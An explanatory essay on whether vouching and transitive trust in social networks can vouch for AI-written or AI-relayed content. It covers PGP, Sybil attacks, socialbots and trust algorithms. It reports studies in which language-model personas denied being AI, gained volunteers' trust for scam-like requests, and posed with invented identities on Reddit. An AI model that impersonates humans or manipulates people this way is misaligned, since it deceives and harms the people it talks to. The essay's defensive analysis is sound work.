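# Can trust passed along social connections vouch for AI-generated or AI-relayed content?

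## What a vouch says, and why trust does not simply pass from one person to the next

People often accept a stranger because someone they trust already has. Employers ask for references, clubs ask for a proposer, and social networks show the friends that two users have in common. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have built software that records who trusts whom and uses those records to estimate how far a user should trust an unfamiliar account. Much of that software dates from when people wrote nearly everything their accounts posted. AI systems now write, summarise and forward much of this content, and some have their own accounts, so it is less clear what a trusted contact's recommendation is evidence of.

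Suppose Alice's old friend Ruth forwards her a short report that one model of carbon monoxide alarm stops working after a year. Ruth did not write it. Her AI assistant summarised it from a post by an account that neither woman knows, and forty other accounts had replied to the post to say that their alarms failed too. Before Alice throws out her alarm, she might ask five things:

1. Who holds the account? This applies to the stranger's account, and to Ruth's as well if someone could have broken into it.
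2. Is the holder one person? One man with a script could have written the post and all forty replies.
3. Is the holder reliable, in the sense of usually being careful and honest about this kind of thing?
4. Where did the message come from, and what happened to it on the way?
5. Is it true?

Alice can answer very few of these questions from her twenty years of friendship with Ruth. She can be fairly sure that Ruth controls her own account and means well, but Ruth may never have opened the original post, and she knows no more about the stranger than Alice does. Answering one question also doesn't settle another, because a real person with a single account can be careless, and a fake account can post something true.

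Content is AI-generated if a model composed it, possibly without anyone having observed what it describes. It is AI-relayed if it originated elsewhere and an AI passed it on, verbatim or in summary. Alice receives AI-relayed content, because the assistant worded a claim that came from the stranger. If the stranger had a model invent the post, the content is also AI-generated and is not based on a real alarm failure. Even if the post is honest, a summary can omit the words "in damp rooms" and turn a narrow warning into a general one. Ruth's honesty doesn't protect Alice from either problem. Ruth's account is AI-assisted, meaning that a real person holds it but an AI produces or sends some of its content.

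### Why trust is not transitive

Software usually represents trust relationships as a trust graph, a network whose nodes are accounts and whose links record who trusts whom. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) writes each link as a triple: the account that trusts, the account it trusts, and a number for how much. The triple (B, C, 0.8) means that B rates C at 0.8. Links run in one direction, so this triple doesn't show how C rates B. Direct trust is based on one's own dealings with a party. Transitive trust is trust in a stranger, inferred from a chain of other people's trust. If A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C to some degree. The chain often depends on a vouch, a recorded statement by one party that others can trust a second party for some purpose.

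A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it must also hold between A and C, as "taller than" does. Trust isn't transitive, and the simplest reason is that people trust each other for particular purposes. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives the example of Alice, who trusts Bob to look after her child, while Bob trusts Eric to fix his car. We can't infer from this whether Alice should trust Eric with her child, or even with her car.

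The inference looks more plausible if every link concerns the same subject, such as cars. Suppose Alice asks Bob to recommend a mechanic, and Bob names Eric. The two links still involve different kinds of trust. Bob trusts Eric to repair cars, which Jøsang calls functional trust. Alice trusts Bob to recognise a good mechanic and to be honest about it, which is referral trust. Bob may give excellent advice about mechanics even if he can't repair a car, and many good mechanics are poor judges of other mechanics. So trust can pass along a chain only if every link but the last is referral trust, the last is functional trust, and all of them concern the same purpose. Ruth's forwarded report doesn't meet these conditions. Alice trusts Ruth as a friend, and perhaps as a judge of restaurants, but has no particular reason to trust her as a judge of anonymous posts about alarms or of AI summaries.

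A chain can meet all these conditions and still mislead. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always given him excellent service. She treats him well only because she would like to go out with him. Bob was right to trust Carol and was honest with Alice, but Alice still gets a worse deal because his experience was sound evidence only of how Carol treats him.

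Another objection to transitivity concerns consent. Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue in *Why isn't trust transitive?* that if trust passes along automatically, Bob can add people to the list of those Alice trusts without asking her, and perhaps without her finding out. She then carries risks she cannot see. Christianson distinguishes trust from reliance, which does pass along. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. But she need not trust Carol if she has some way to check the result. This seems the right way to think about Ruth's assistant. Alice is relying on the assistant, on the stranger and on whatever the stranger relied on. A link to the original post would let her check the assistant's part, but not the stranger's.

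Transitive trust is still useful, since people act on recommendations all the time and mostly benefit. But groups in which trust is always mutual and passes through every member seem to be rare. *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, a paper in social epistemology, finds that the groups that come close tend to be small, with three to fifteen members.

### Putting a number on a chain

Designers of trust software generally accept that a recommendation should carry some weight, but less than first-hand experience. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, describe trust as transferring across connections "albeit with some reduction". The simplest way to calculate the reduction is to multiply the trust values along the path. If Alice trusts Bob's recommendations at 0.9 and Bob trusts Eric at 0.8, Alice's transitive trust in Eric is 0.9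 × 0.8 = 0.72. Trust falls quickly over longer chains, and five links of 0.9 give about 0.59.

To see what this assumes, treat the numbers as probabilities. With probability 0.9 Bob's recommendation is sound, and in that case Eric is a good mechanic with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the recommendation is worthless, and Eric is then good with some unknown probability q. The full expression is

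0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × q

and multiplying along the path sets q to zero. If half of all mechanics are good and Bob merely guesses when he is wrong, q is 0.5 and the answer is 0.77. Leaving out the second term is therefore a cautious choice, and a sensible one if a bad recommender might be in league with bad mechanics.

The other assumptions are less cautious. Alice's 0.9 has to measure Bob's judgement of mechanics, not how much she likes him. Bob's 0.8 has to mean the same as a 0.8 from Alice. DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu complain that most trust systems map trust to numbers arbitrarily, and if they are right, 0.72 is more precise than the ratings used to calculate it. Eric also has to treat Alice as he treats Bob, an assumption that failed in the case of Carol's garage.

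Problems also arise when several chains lead to the same stranger. Suppose Bob and Dan both recommend Eric, and each path comes to 0.72. If the two recommendations are independent, a program might reasonably combine them as 1 − 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.92. But if Dan has never met Eric and is only repeating what Bob told him, Dan's recommendation adds no new evidence, and the figure should stay at 0.72. The two recommendations share one evidence root, the original observation or assertion they both depend on. Jøsang's remedy is to require people to base referrals only on first-hand experience, or to remove what they heard from others before passing an opinion on. This is hard because people seldom remember where they picked up an opinion. An AI assistant that blends several posts into one paragraph makes it harder still, unless it keeps track of its sources.

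### PGP's web of trust

The first large system to use these ideas was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), the email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Each PGP user has a secret private key and a matching public key that they give out. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. But anyone can make a key and label it with Blake's name, so somebody has to confirm that a key belongs to the person on the label. Zimmermann wanted users to do this for each other instead of leaving it to a central office. If Alice meets Blake and checks his key, she can sign it with her private key. Her signature is a vouch that the key is his, and the network of such signatures is called the web of trust.

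GnuPG is the standard free version of PGP. Its handbook chapter on the subject, GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring*, separates two judgements that people easily run together. A key's validity is how confident Alice can be that the key belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is how well she thinks that person checks other people's keys before signing them. She may be certain that a key is Blake's and also think that Blake would sign anything. Alice sets owner trust by hand, as unknown, none, marginal or full, and GnuPG keeps her choice private. By default, it then accepts a key as valid if both of these conditions hold:

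- Alice has signed the key herself, or one valid key whose owner she trusts fully has signed it, or three valid keys whose owners she trusts marginally have.
- The path of signatures from the key back to Alice's own is no more than five steps long.

So GnuPG counts signatures and cuts off long chains instead of multiplying, as the discounting rule would. Users can change all three numbers. In the handbook's example, two marginal signatures are enough and the longest allowed path is three steps. Alice has signed Blake's and Dharma's keys. If she fully trusts Dharma, the keys Dharma has signed, Chloe's and Francis's, also become valid. If she trusts both Blake and Dharma only marginally, Chloe's key is still valid because both have signed it, but Francis's is not because only Dharma has. Geoff's key is not valid even if Alice fully trusts everyone on the path to it, because it is four steps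 from hers.

Trust in a "web of trust" is less transitive than the name suggests. Alice's confidence in keys travels along the chain, but her confidence in people as judges of keys does not. Shaw (2008) confirmed on the GnuPG mailing list, in *max-cert-depth and "chains of trust" in GPG*, that Alice has to decide for herself about every person whose signatures she counts. Bob may think Charlie a good signer, and Alice may disagree. The exception is a "trust signature", with which Bob states both that he has checked Charlie's key and that he trusts Charlie to make signatures on his behalf. This separation of trust in keys from trust in signers is close to Jøsang's distinction between functional and referral trust. It requires a lot of manual work, but it answers Christianson and Harbison's complaint fairly well, because nobody becomes one of Alice's judges unless she chooses them or accepts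 a trust signature.

A signature on a key establishes, at best, that the key belongs to a certain human being. The signer may have checked a passport and a string of characters, but could not have checked anything the key will sign later. Suppose Blake, whose key a dozen careful people have signed, gives an AI agent access to his mail program, which signs every outgoing message automatically. All the signatures will be valid, but they will show a recipient only that something with access to Blake's key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. They won't show whether Blake wrote the message, read it, or knows that it exists. Of Alice's five questions, the web of trust answers the one about who holds the key well and the one about where a message came from in part. It was never meant to establish reliability or truth.

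A cryptographic signature stops an outsider from impersonating Blake, but it shows that Blake wrote a message only if he alone controls the key and he writes what he signs. He can break the first condition by installing an assistant that can use the key, and the second by pasting in a chatbot's answer. Squishy Computer's essay *LLMs break the internet. Signing everything fixes it* depends on both conditions when it proposes signatures and new webs of trust as the cure for machine-made fakes, on the grounds that AI "cannot fake a cryptographic signature". The essay concedes that passing trust from person to person does not scale beyond about 150 people, and it turns to reputation for larger groups.

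The web of trust also had trouble with vouches from people nobody knew. In 2019 someone attached hundreds of thousands of signatures to the keys of two well-known developers. The main key servers let anyone add a signature to anyone's key, so people who wanted those keys had to download tens of megabytes instead of tens of kilobytes (Neal 2019). The junk signatures did not change which keys GnuPG accepted as valid, because it ignores signatures from keys that Alice has no reason to accept, but they made the two developers' keys a nuisance to use. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, dkg, one of the two developers, pointed users to a newer key server that does not distribute other people's signatures. That stops the flooding, but the server also does not carry the vouches that the web of trust depends on.

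### The Sybil attack

A system that counts vouches from anyone it has already admitted is more vulnerable than GnuPG, because an attacker can create many identities and have them vouch for one another. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and each false identity a Sybil. The standard result comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system can meet.

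Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, imagined a computer that receives messages from strangers and has to decide which of them are distinct. With no authority to ask, it can test the strangers itself or rely on strangers it has already accepted to vouch for the others. The only direct test is to set a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving many puzzles at once. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants, unless the test is too hard for the weakest one to pass. And unless the computer tests everyone at the same time, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by using the same machine for one identity after another.

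Vouching makes the problem worse. If the computer accepts any newcomer vouched for by three accepted identities, three colluding attackers can each get accepted honestly and then vouch for any number of false identities. A single attacker with the resources of four minimal participants can do the same by first passing as three participants. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if honest participants test newcomers at different times. It can present one identity to the first three participants, another to the next three, and so on, so that with 3,000 honest participants it gets 1,000 identities accepted.

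Ruling all this out would require that everyone have nearly the same resources, that every participant test every identity simultaneously, and that the number of vouchers required exceed the number of bad participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in 2002, and they seem unlikely to have become more realistic since.

Douceur names PGP's web of trust as the kind of scheme his result undermines. I think it applies less to GnuPG's version, where Alice chooses whose vouches count and can start from people she has met. The result is most damaging where strangers' vouches count automatically. Later work on "sybilproof" reputation rules, under which nobody gains by creating Sybils, also measures trust from a chosen starting point.

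A central authority is also only a partial answer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification can eliminate the attack only if the authority ensures that each party has exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. Even a perfect authority would settle only the second of Alice's questions. If it certified that forty different people had replied to the post about the alarm, all forty could still be wrong or could have asked the same chatbot.

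### Three costs that AI lowers

Even if Sybil attacks are always possible, vouching worked partly because abusing it took effort. AI reduces that effort in three places, though not equally.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes identities as essentially free in an open network where an identity is just a cryptographic key. They were nearly free before language models too, but making an account look established took work. It needed a biography, opinions and a few years of small talk, and a model can now write all of that. Anyone with a bad record can drop it and start again with a new identity, so everybody has to treat new accounts with suspicion, which hurts honest newcomers.

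AI might also make it easier to keep up the relationships that earn trust. The best-known case of an attacker earning trust this way is the attack on XZ, a widely used Linux utility. According to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, a Linux Foundation project, a fictitious developer took two years to gain maintainer status there. An attacker working by hand cannot put two years of patient, helpful work into many projects at once, but an AI agent might keep up dozens of such relationships in parallel. The XZ case shows only how much work this used to take, and is not evidence that an AI has done the same. Linux kernel developers still need two colleagues to sign their keys, and where that means meeting in person, a language model is not much help to an impostor. But the procedure is slow and exposes who knows whom, so Reed, Gore and Montgomery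 (2026), in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, proposed replacing it with cryptographic proof that a contributor is a real person.

The largest change is probably that plausible work now takes much less effort to produce. In 2011, after a break-in at kernel.org, Linus Torvalds checked a few cryptographic signatures but put more weight on reading the code changes and emails. In remarks reported in Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, he said he was convinced by "a person acting like you expect a person to act". That was a good test when only a competent programmer could pass it, but language models now write both code changes and emails. Prost argues that when text takes almost no effort to produce, every signal that relies on content merely existing becomes weaker. This seems right, although he asserts the drop in effort without measuring it.

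Prost suggests rationing actions by human time. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so an honest reviewer needs about half an hour to read a 7,000-word paper, and a review that arrives five minutes after the reviewer first opened the paper cannot be based on reading it. But an AI agent can wait half an hour before it submits. Prost also points out that such limits apply to each identity separately, so an attacker can submit more reviews by creating more identities.

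## Mutual friends as a reason to trust: from Facebook socialbots to accounts run by language models

An attacker who has created a hundred identities still needs people to connect with those identities. On a social network, often the only check on a stranger is a user's quick look at a friend request. The user sees a name, a photo and six friends in common, and accepts, assuming that one of the six knows the person.

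A Facebook friendship shows only that one account sent a request and another accepted it, whereas someone who signs a PGP key claims to have checked whose key it is. None of the six mutual friends has claimed to know the stranger, and the user never chose them as judges of strangers. Trusting a stranger because of mutual friends still works tolerably well as long as fake accounts find it hard to make their first few friends.

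### The 2011 socialbot experiment

For *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks, 49 with male profiles and 53 with female ones. The software posted random quotations as status updates and sent friend requests, first to random users and then to the friends of people who had accepted.

| Who received the request | Sent | Accepted | Rate |
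|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers picked at random | 5,053 | 976 | 19.3% |
| Friends of people who had accepted | 3,517 | 1,921 (or 2,079) | 54.6% (or 59%) |
| Total | 8,570 | 3,055 | 35.6% |

The second row has two figures because Boshmaf and colleagues report 1,921 acceptances for that phase, which is inconsistent with their own total. The Register (2011) reported 2,079, which matches the total. With either figure, the acceptance rate was about three times as high when there was a mutual friend. The rate also rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%.

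Sociologists call this pattern triadic closure: two people who share a friend are more likely to become friends themselves. It lets a fake account build on each success:

1. The account starts with no friends in common with anyone. Each bot sent about fifty requests to strangers, and about ten of them accepted.
2. The average Facebook user had about 130 friends at the time. Ten acceptances therefore put the bot one step away from as many as 1,300 people, all of whom would see at least one mutual friend beside its next request.
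3. More than half of the people who got such a request accepted it, and each acceptance added another list of friends to the pool.
4. The lists overlap, because friends of friends often know each other. Some people therefore saw several mutual friends, and they accepted more often still.

By the end, the bots' 3,055 friends had more than a million other friends in total. People in this wider circle had sent the bots 331 friend requests.

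No one in this chain ever had evidence that the account belonged to a person. The first 976 people had seen only a profile, and many who accepted later were probably relying on them. Ten mutual friends can look like ten separate judgements even when most of them accepted the account because a few others had carelessly done so.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of mutual friends, since they weren't assigned at random. Users with many friends were more likely to accept a stranger, and they also appear on more friend lists. Friends of people who accept strangers may also be unusually willing to accept them. Part of the jump from 19% to 55% could therefore reflect who received the second round of requests. Nobody asked the users why they had accepted, either.

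Users who accepted a bot's friend request exposed their friends' information as well as their own. Before the experiment, the bots could see the email addresses of 2.4% of the users they later befriended, and afterwards they could see 71.8%. Among those users' friends, who had not accepted a request themselves, the share with a visible birth date rose from 4.5% to 53.8%. Christianson and Harbison warned about this kind of hidden risk.

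### What a friendship with a fake account costs

Many methods for finding fake accounts, including the SybilRank system at the Spanish social network Tuenti, assume that attack edges are scarce. An attack edge is a link from an honest account to one the attacker controls. If such links are hard to get, even a large group of fakes will have only a few links to the rest of the network, and an algorithm can look for this pattern.

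The market price suggests that connections to users are not hard to get. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues reported in *Íntegro* (2015) that an attacker could connect fake accounts to 1,000 users for $26 or less, under three cents each. They also revisited a Facebook dataset from early 2011 and found 8,888 users who had received a friend request from a fake account and were still active two years later. Of these, 32.4% had accepted a single request from a fake account posing as a stranger.

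That price is more than ten years old, and it covers only the connection. A contact who never says anything sensible isn't much use for passing on a claim about carbon monoxide alarms, and in 2011 an attacker who wanted a real relationship had to pay a person to write the messages.

### Accounts run by language models

The closest research to a direct comparison between human and AI operators concerns romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend people online for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 volunteers they would get to know two people by text message over seven days. One partner was a person, and the other was a program that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both followed the same general plan for building rapport and, on the last day, asked the volunteer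 to install a harmless app.

The volunteers trusted the AI partner more. The difference was statistically significant for overall trust (p = 0.007) and emotional trust, but not for how reliable the partner seemed. They also sent the AI partner 70 to 80% of their messages, and one said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." When the AI partner asked them to install the app, 46% (roughly ten people) did, compared with 18% (roughly four) for the human partner.

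The numbers are small and the comparison is uneven. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs and may not have tried very hard. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so some of the gap in installations could come from the apps. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The study also skipped the stage at which people rely on mutual friends. The researchers introduced the partners themselves and asked the volunteers to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so in effect a university had vouched for both strangers. The result is decent evidence that a model can hold and deepen trust for a week once somebody has introduced it.

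Some volunteers became suspicious. At least one asked directly whether the partner was using AI, and a denial reassured them. Gressel and colleagues also instructed three commercial models to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five such questions, twenty times per question. None of the 300 answers revealed that the speaker was an AI. Newer models may behave differently, but an account's statements about itself are poor evidence of who is running it.

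Their interviews with people inside the criminal compounds suggest that building friendships with targets still takes human labour, even with AI. All 34 insiders whom they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate or polish messages or to draft replies. None described a fully automated operation, mainly because the labour of trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying for a model through its programming interface. Model prices have been falling, so this may not last.

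*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) tests more directly who connects with whom, using small artificial networks. Participants chose whom to follow over three rounds, and some networks included an AI account that argued for accurate beliefs. In those networks, 70.2% of participants followed the AI at least once, and over half of those kept following it throughout. Participants also tended to follow people whose views were close to the AI's. So an AI account can change which humans trust each other as well as gain followers. The effect was benign here because the AI was right. Following a bad account in an experiment carries little risk, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how readily people would let an AI account into their own circle of friends.

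### The Reddit experiment

The best-known field test took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone, in a study reported in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed an archive of these replies, containing 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

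The AI accounts collected 137 deltas, or about nine per hundred comments in the archive. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives higher success rates of 18% for replies tailored to what the AI could infer about the poster and 17% for replies without tailoring, against about 3% for human users. These percentages presumably leave out many of the comments, but without the full paper, nobody can check how the team chose which ones to count.

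Much of the replies' authority came from invented identities. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or a personal history. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. On an anonymous forum, a claim like this partly takes the place of a mutual friend on Facebook, since it gives the reader a reason to believe a stranger. But Jaidka and Ahmed coded only the text of the comments, so their figures don't show whether the false identities changed any minds.

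The forum's moderators objected that the team had manipulated people without their consent and had broken the rule against AI-written comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but defended the study, arguing that the question was important, that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it also said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but it later told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

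Even taken at face value, the results are about argument, not friendship. Posters had asked for counterarguments, usually met each account only once, and lost nothing by awarding a delta. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the general finding about argument with a much larger set of experiments. It pools 16,088 conversations and finds that recent models shift political attitudes more than expert human persuaders do. Those were also single conversations, and a person can change their mind after a good argument without trusting whoever made it.

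The Reddit accounts also provide little evidence about coordinated personas, meaning groups of AI accounts that support one another. One team controlled all 33, but it spread their comments over 1,515 threads, so they almost never appeared together. A test of coordination would have to let AI accounts befriend each other's contacts, support each other's claims and continue for months. The 2011 bots could befriend each other's contacts, and current models could probably do all three, but none of these studies combined them.

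### How real users give fake accounts away

Even in the 2011 experiment, some users were suspicious of the bots. Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 bots because users had reported them as spam. Its automatic defences apparently missed the campaign.

Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, found a way to use these reactions. Facebook knows which of its established accounts are real and which are fake, so it can calculate how often each user has accepted requests from each kind. More than a third of users were at least one and a half times as likely to accept one kind of request as the other, and some were eight times as likely to accept a request from a real person as from a fake account. These differences are more helpful than a new account's overall rejection rate, since many fakes, like many real users, are rarely turned down.

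How strongly a mutual friend vouches for an account depends on how selectively that friend accepts requests. Suppose that half of the unfamiliar requests Alice receives are fake, and that one comes from an account her friend Dana has accepted. If Dana accepts real people eight times as often as fakes, the odds that the account is real rise from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89%. If a second friend, as careful as Dana, also accepted the account without following Dana's lead, the odds would rise to 64:1. If Dana accepts everybody, her acceptance is no evidence that the account is real, and the odds stay at 1:1.

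SybilEdge, the algorithm that Breuer and colleagues built, adds up evidence of this sort for accounts that are less than a week old or have sent fewer than fifty requests. It also considers whom the newcomer tries to befriend. About 65% of users were at least one and a half times as likely to receive a request from one kind of account, real or fake, as from the other, so a newcomer's choice of targets helps to classify it before anyone has replied. On Facebook's data the method reached an AUC above 0.9, meaning it rated a randomly chosen new fake account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen new real one more than nine times out of ten. Early detection matters because 86% of the strangers who accepted a bot's request in 2011 did so within three days.

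This is good evidence that a platform can learn from its users' choices, but it doesn't make counting mutual friends a reliable test. Nearly two thirds of users showed no strong preference either way, and Alice can't see which of her friends are careful. Facebook can, but it shows her only the number of mutual friends. SybilEdge also learned from fakes that Facebook had already identified, in the years before language models could run an account. Breuer and colleagues checked that it could handle mislabelled accounts and several strategies for choosing targets. But people may respond differently to an account that chats pleasantly for a fortnight before sending any friend requests than they did to those older fakes.

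### Personhood credentials

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that some systems depend on the assumption that a human is on the other side of an interaction, and that this assumption is becoming less reliable. The main proposal for restoring it is the personhood credential, a proof that an account belongs to one distinct human. Reed, Gore and Montgomery's scheme for Linux kernel developers is one example.

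In a typical design, an issuer such as a government office first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it. The credential is stored on her phone. When she joins a website, the phone proves that she holds a valid credential without revealing her name. It also generates a code that is always the same for her on that site but different on every other site. If she tries to open a second account on the same site, the site detects the repeated code. Two sites can't tell that they share a customer by comparing their codes.

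Such a rule would have made the 2011 experiment much harder, because it would have required 102 willing people or 102 borrowed or stolen credentials. The Zurich team would have needed 33 such people or credentials.

If a site accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, one person may be able to open five accounts. Credentials would also be for sale. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identities used to set up fake profiles often cost $70 to $100. If a personhood credential cost $100, an account with thirty friends, the average for the 2011 bots, would cost about $3.30 per attack edge, more than a hundred times the old market price. But credentials don't limit how many friends an account can have. For an account with 1,000 friends, the cost would fall to ten cents each, and Facebook allows 5,000. Credentials are therefore much better at stopping large numbers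 of accounts with few friends than at stopping a few accounts that patiently gather many. Language models make this second kind of account easier to run.

They also create problems for honest people. Someone without identity documents may be unable to get a credential, and someone who keeps a second account to escape a violent former partner would have to give it up, unless the site made exceptions that attackers could also use.

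The larger gap is that a credential doesn't show who writes the messages. The workers in the scam compounds, many of them held there by force, are real, distinct people, and each could pass a personhood check before pasting in a reply from ChatGPT. In Zurich, the human who read each AI-written comment before it went up could have passed one too. In a harmless case, Alice's friend Ruth is a person, but her assistant wrote the summary she forwarded. A site could ask for fresh proof with every message, but Ruth could provide it by tapping her phone, and the assistant could still write and send the message.

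## How trust algorithms work, and what they guarantee against fake identities

Personhood credentials are meant to limit how many accounts one person can open. Most trust algorithms instead assume that an attacker can open unlimited accounts, and are designed to make the extra ones useless. An attacker can choose whom his accounts trust, but he can't make honest people trust them. A good rule should therefore score an account by the trust it receives from accounts the attacker doesn't control.

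Trust algorithms fall into two families. One simulates a walk along the links of the trust graph and measures how often it visits each account. The other treats the links as pipes and measures how much trust can flow through them.

### Random-walk scores: EigenTrust and PageRank

In a file-sharing network, people download files directly from one another's computers, called peers, and some peers hand out fakes. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed giving each peer a single trust value based on its history of uploads, so that others could avoid the bad ones. The calculation has three steps:

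1. Each peer i takes the number of good downloads it has had from peer j, subtracts the bad ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
2. Peer i divides each of these figures by their total, so that its ratings of everyone add up to 1. The result, c_ij, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. The division stops a peer from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. The algorithm combines everyone's ratings, weighting each peer's opinion by that peer's own trust value.

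The third step uses the formula

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

Here t is the list of trust values, one for each peer, which add up to 1. C is the table of all the shares c_ij, and the T flips its rows and columns so that the multiplication adds up the trust each peer receives. The list p divides a total of 1 among a few pre-trusted peers, chosen at the start, and gives everyone else zero. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the pre-trusted peers get. For a single peer j, the formula says

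t_j = (1 − a)(c_1j·t_1 + c_2j·t_2 + …) + a·p_j

Since t appears on both sides, the algorithm starts from a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

A peer's trust value is also the share of time a random walker spends at that peer. At each step, the walker either follows a link from its current peer, with probability 1 − a, choosing links in proportion to trust, or jumps to a pre-trusted peer, with probability a.

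PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, does much the same with web pages and hyperlinks. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, says the main difference is that jumps can land on any page in PageRank, but only on a pre-trusted peer in EigenTrust.

For example, suppose a seed trusts an honest account H with weight 3 and a compromised account M with weight 1, both trust the seed in return, and a is 0.15. M then drops its link to the seed, creates ten Sybils, divides all its trust among them, and has each Sybil trust only M. In the table, jumps can land on any account in the "unseeded" case and always land on the seed in the "seeded" case.

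| Share of the walker's time | Unseeded, before | Unseeded, after | Seeded, before | Seeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| H | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| M | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Ten Sybils together | – | 0.48 | – | 0.21 |

Without a seed, M's score nearly triples, and each Sybil scores slightly more than the seed. Most jumps now land on M or a Sybil, because they are eleven of the thirteen accounts. A walker that reaches any of them stays among them until its next jump, since M links only to Sybils and they link only back to M. Tang gives a similar example in which one Sybil raises an account's PageRank from 0.21 to 0.41.

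With a seed, the jumps no longer land on Sybils, but the trap still more than doubles M's score, and it would raise the score just as much with one Sybil as with ten. M overtakes H, even though the seed trusts H three times as much as M.

The gain is limited because a trapped walker has a 15% chance of jumping away at each step, so it stays for 1/0.15, or about 6.7, steps on average. More generally, Tran, Min and colleagues state in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* that Sybils can amplify an attacker's score by a factor of 1/ε, where ε is the probability of a jump. Jumping more often lowers that factor but makes the scores depend more on whom the seed happens to know directly.

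Tang also finds the use of pre-trusted peers unsatisfying, because it is unclear where they come from and how anyone can be sure none is malicious. The founders might be suitable in a small network, but in a large one somebody has to choose the peers, and everyone else's scores depend on that choice.

In 2007, Sheldon and Hopcroft proposed a score called hitting time to counter the trap. It depends on whether the walker reaches an account before its next jump, not on how long the walker stays there. M controls only what happens after the walker arrives, so it can't raise its own score by keeping the walker there.

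### Flow scores: max-flow trust and Advogato

Flow algorithms give each link a capacity. An account's score is the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from the seed without exceeding the capacity of any link. This maximum equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate the account from the seed (the max-flow min-cut theorem).

In the example, the seed's link to H has capacity 3 and its link to M has capacity 1, so H scores 3 and M scores 1. When M creates its ten Sybils, it can give its links to them any capacity, even a million. But all flow to a Sybil must pass through the seed's link to M. That link is a cut of capacity 1, so no Sybil can score more than 1, and M's own score doesn't change.

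This leaves open whether the limit of 1 applies to each Sybil or to all of them together. If a program calculates a separate flow for each account, every Sybil scores 1, and M and its Sybils total 11. If it calculates one flow for all eleven accounts at once, they must share a single unit.

Advogato was a community site for free-software developers that Raph Levien started in 1999. Members certified one another, and the site made a single calculation for everybody of how much trust could flow from a few seed accounts along those certificates. Each accepted account used up one unit of trust. Capacities were large near the seeds and shrank with distance, so an attacker certified only by members far from the seeds could get very few accounts accepted. Tran and colleagues object that Advogato gives a score above zero to only a small set of accounts, which would leave most users of a large site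 unable to vote.

### SumUp: about one bogus vote per attack edge

Tran and colleagues designed SumUp to count votes on articles or videos without letting Sybils dominate the result. It calculates a single flow between a trusted vote collector and all the voters, and each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link along its path. If every link had capacity 1, each attack edge could carry only one bogus vote, however many Sybils the attacker created. But a collector with ten links could then collect only ten votes, even if a thousand honest people voted.

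SumUp solves this by making the links near the collector wider:

1. The collector starts with a number of tickets, initially 100, and divides them among its links.
2. Each account that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its links to accounts one step further from the collector.
3. A link's capacity is the number of tickets that passed along it plus one. Where the tickets have run out, every link has capacity 1.
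4. If the votes collected exceed half the number of tickets, SumUp doubles the tickets and starts again.

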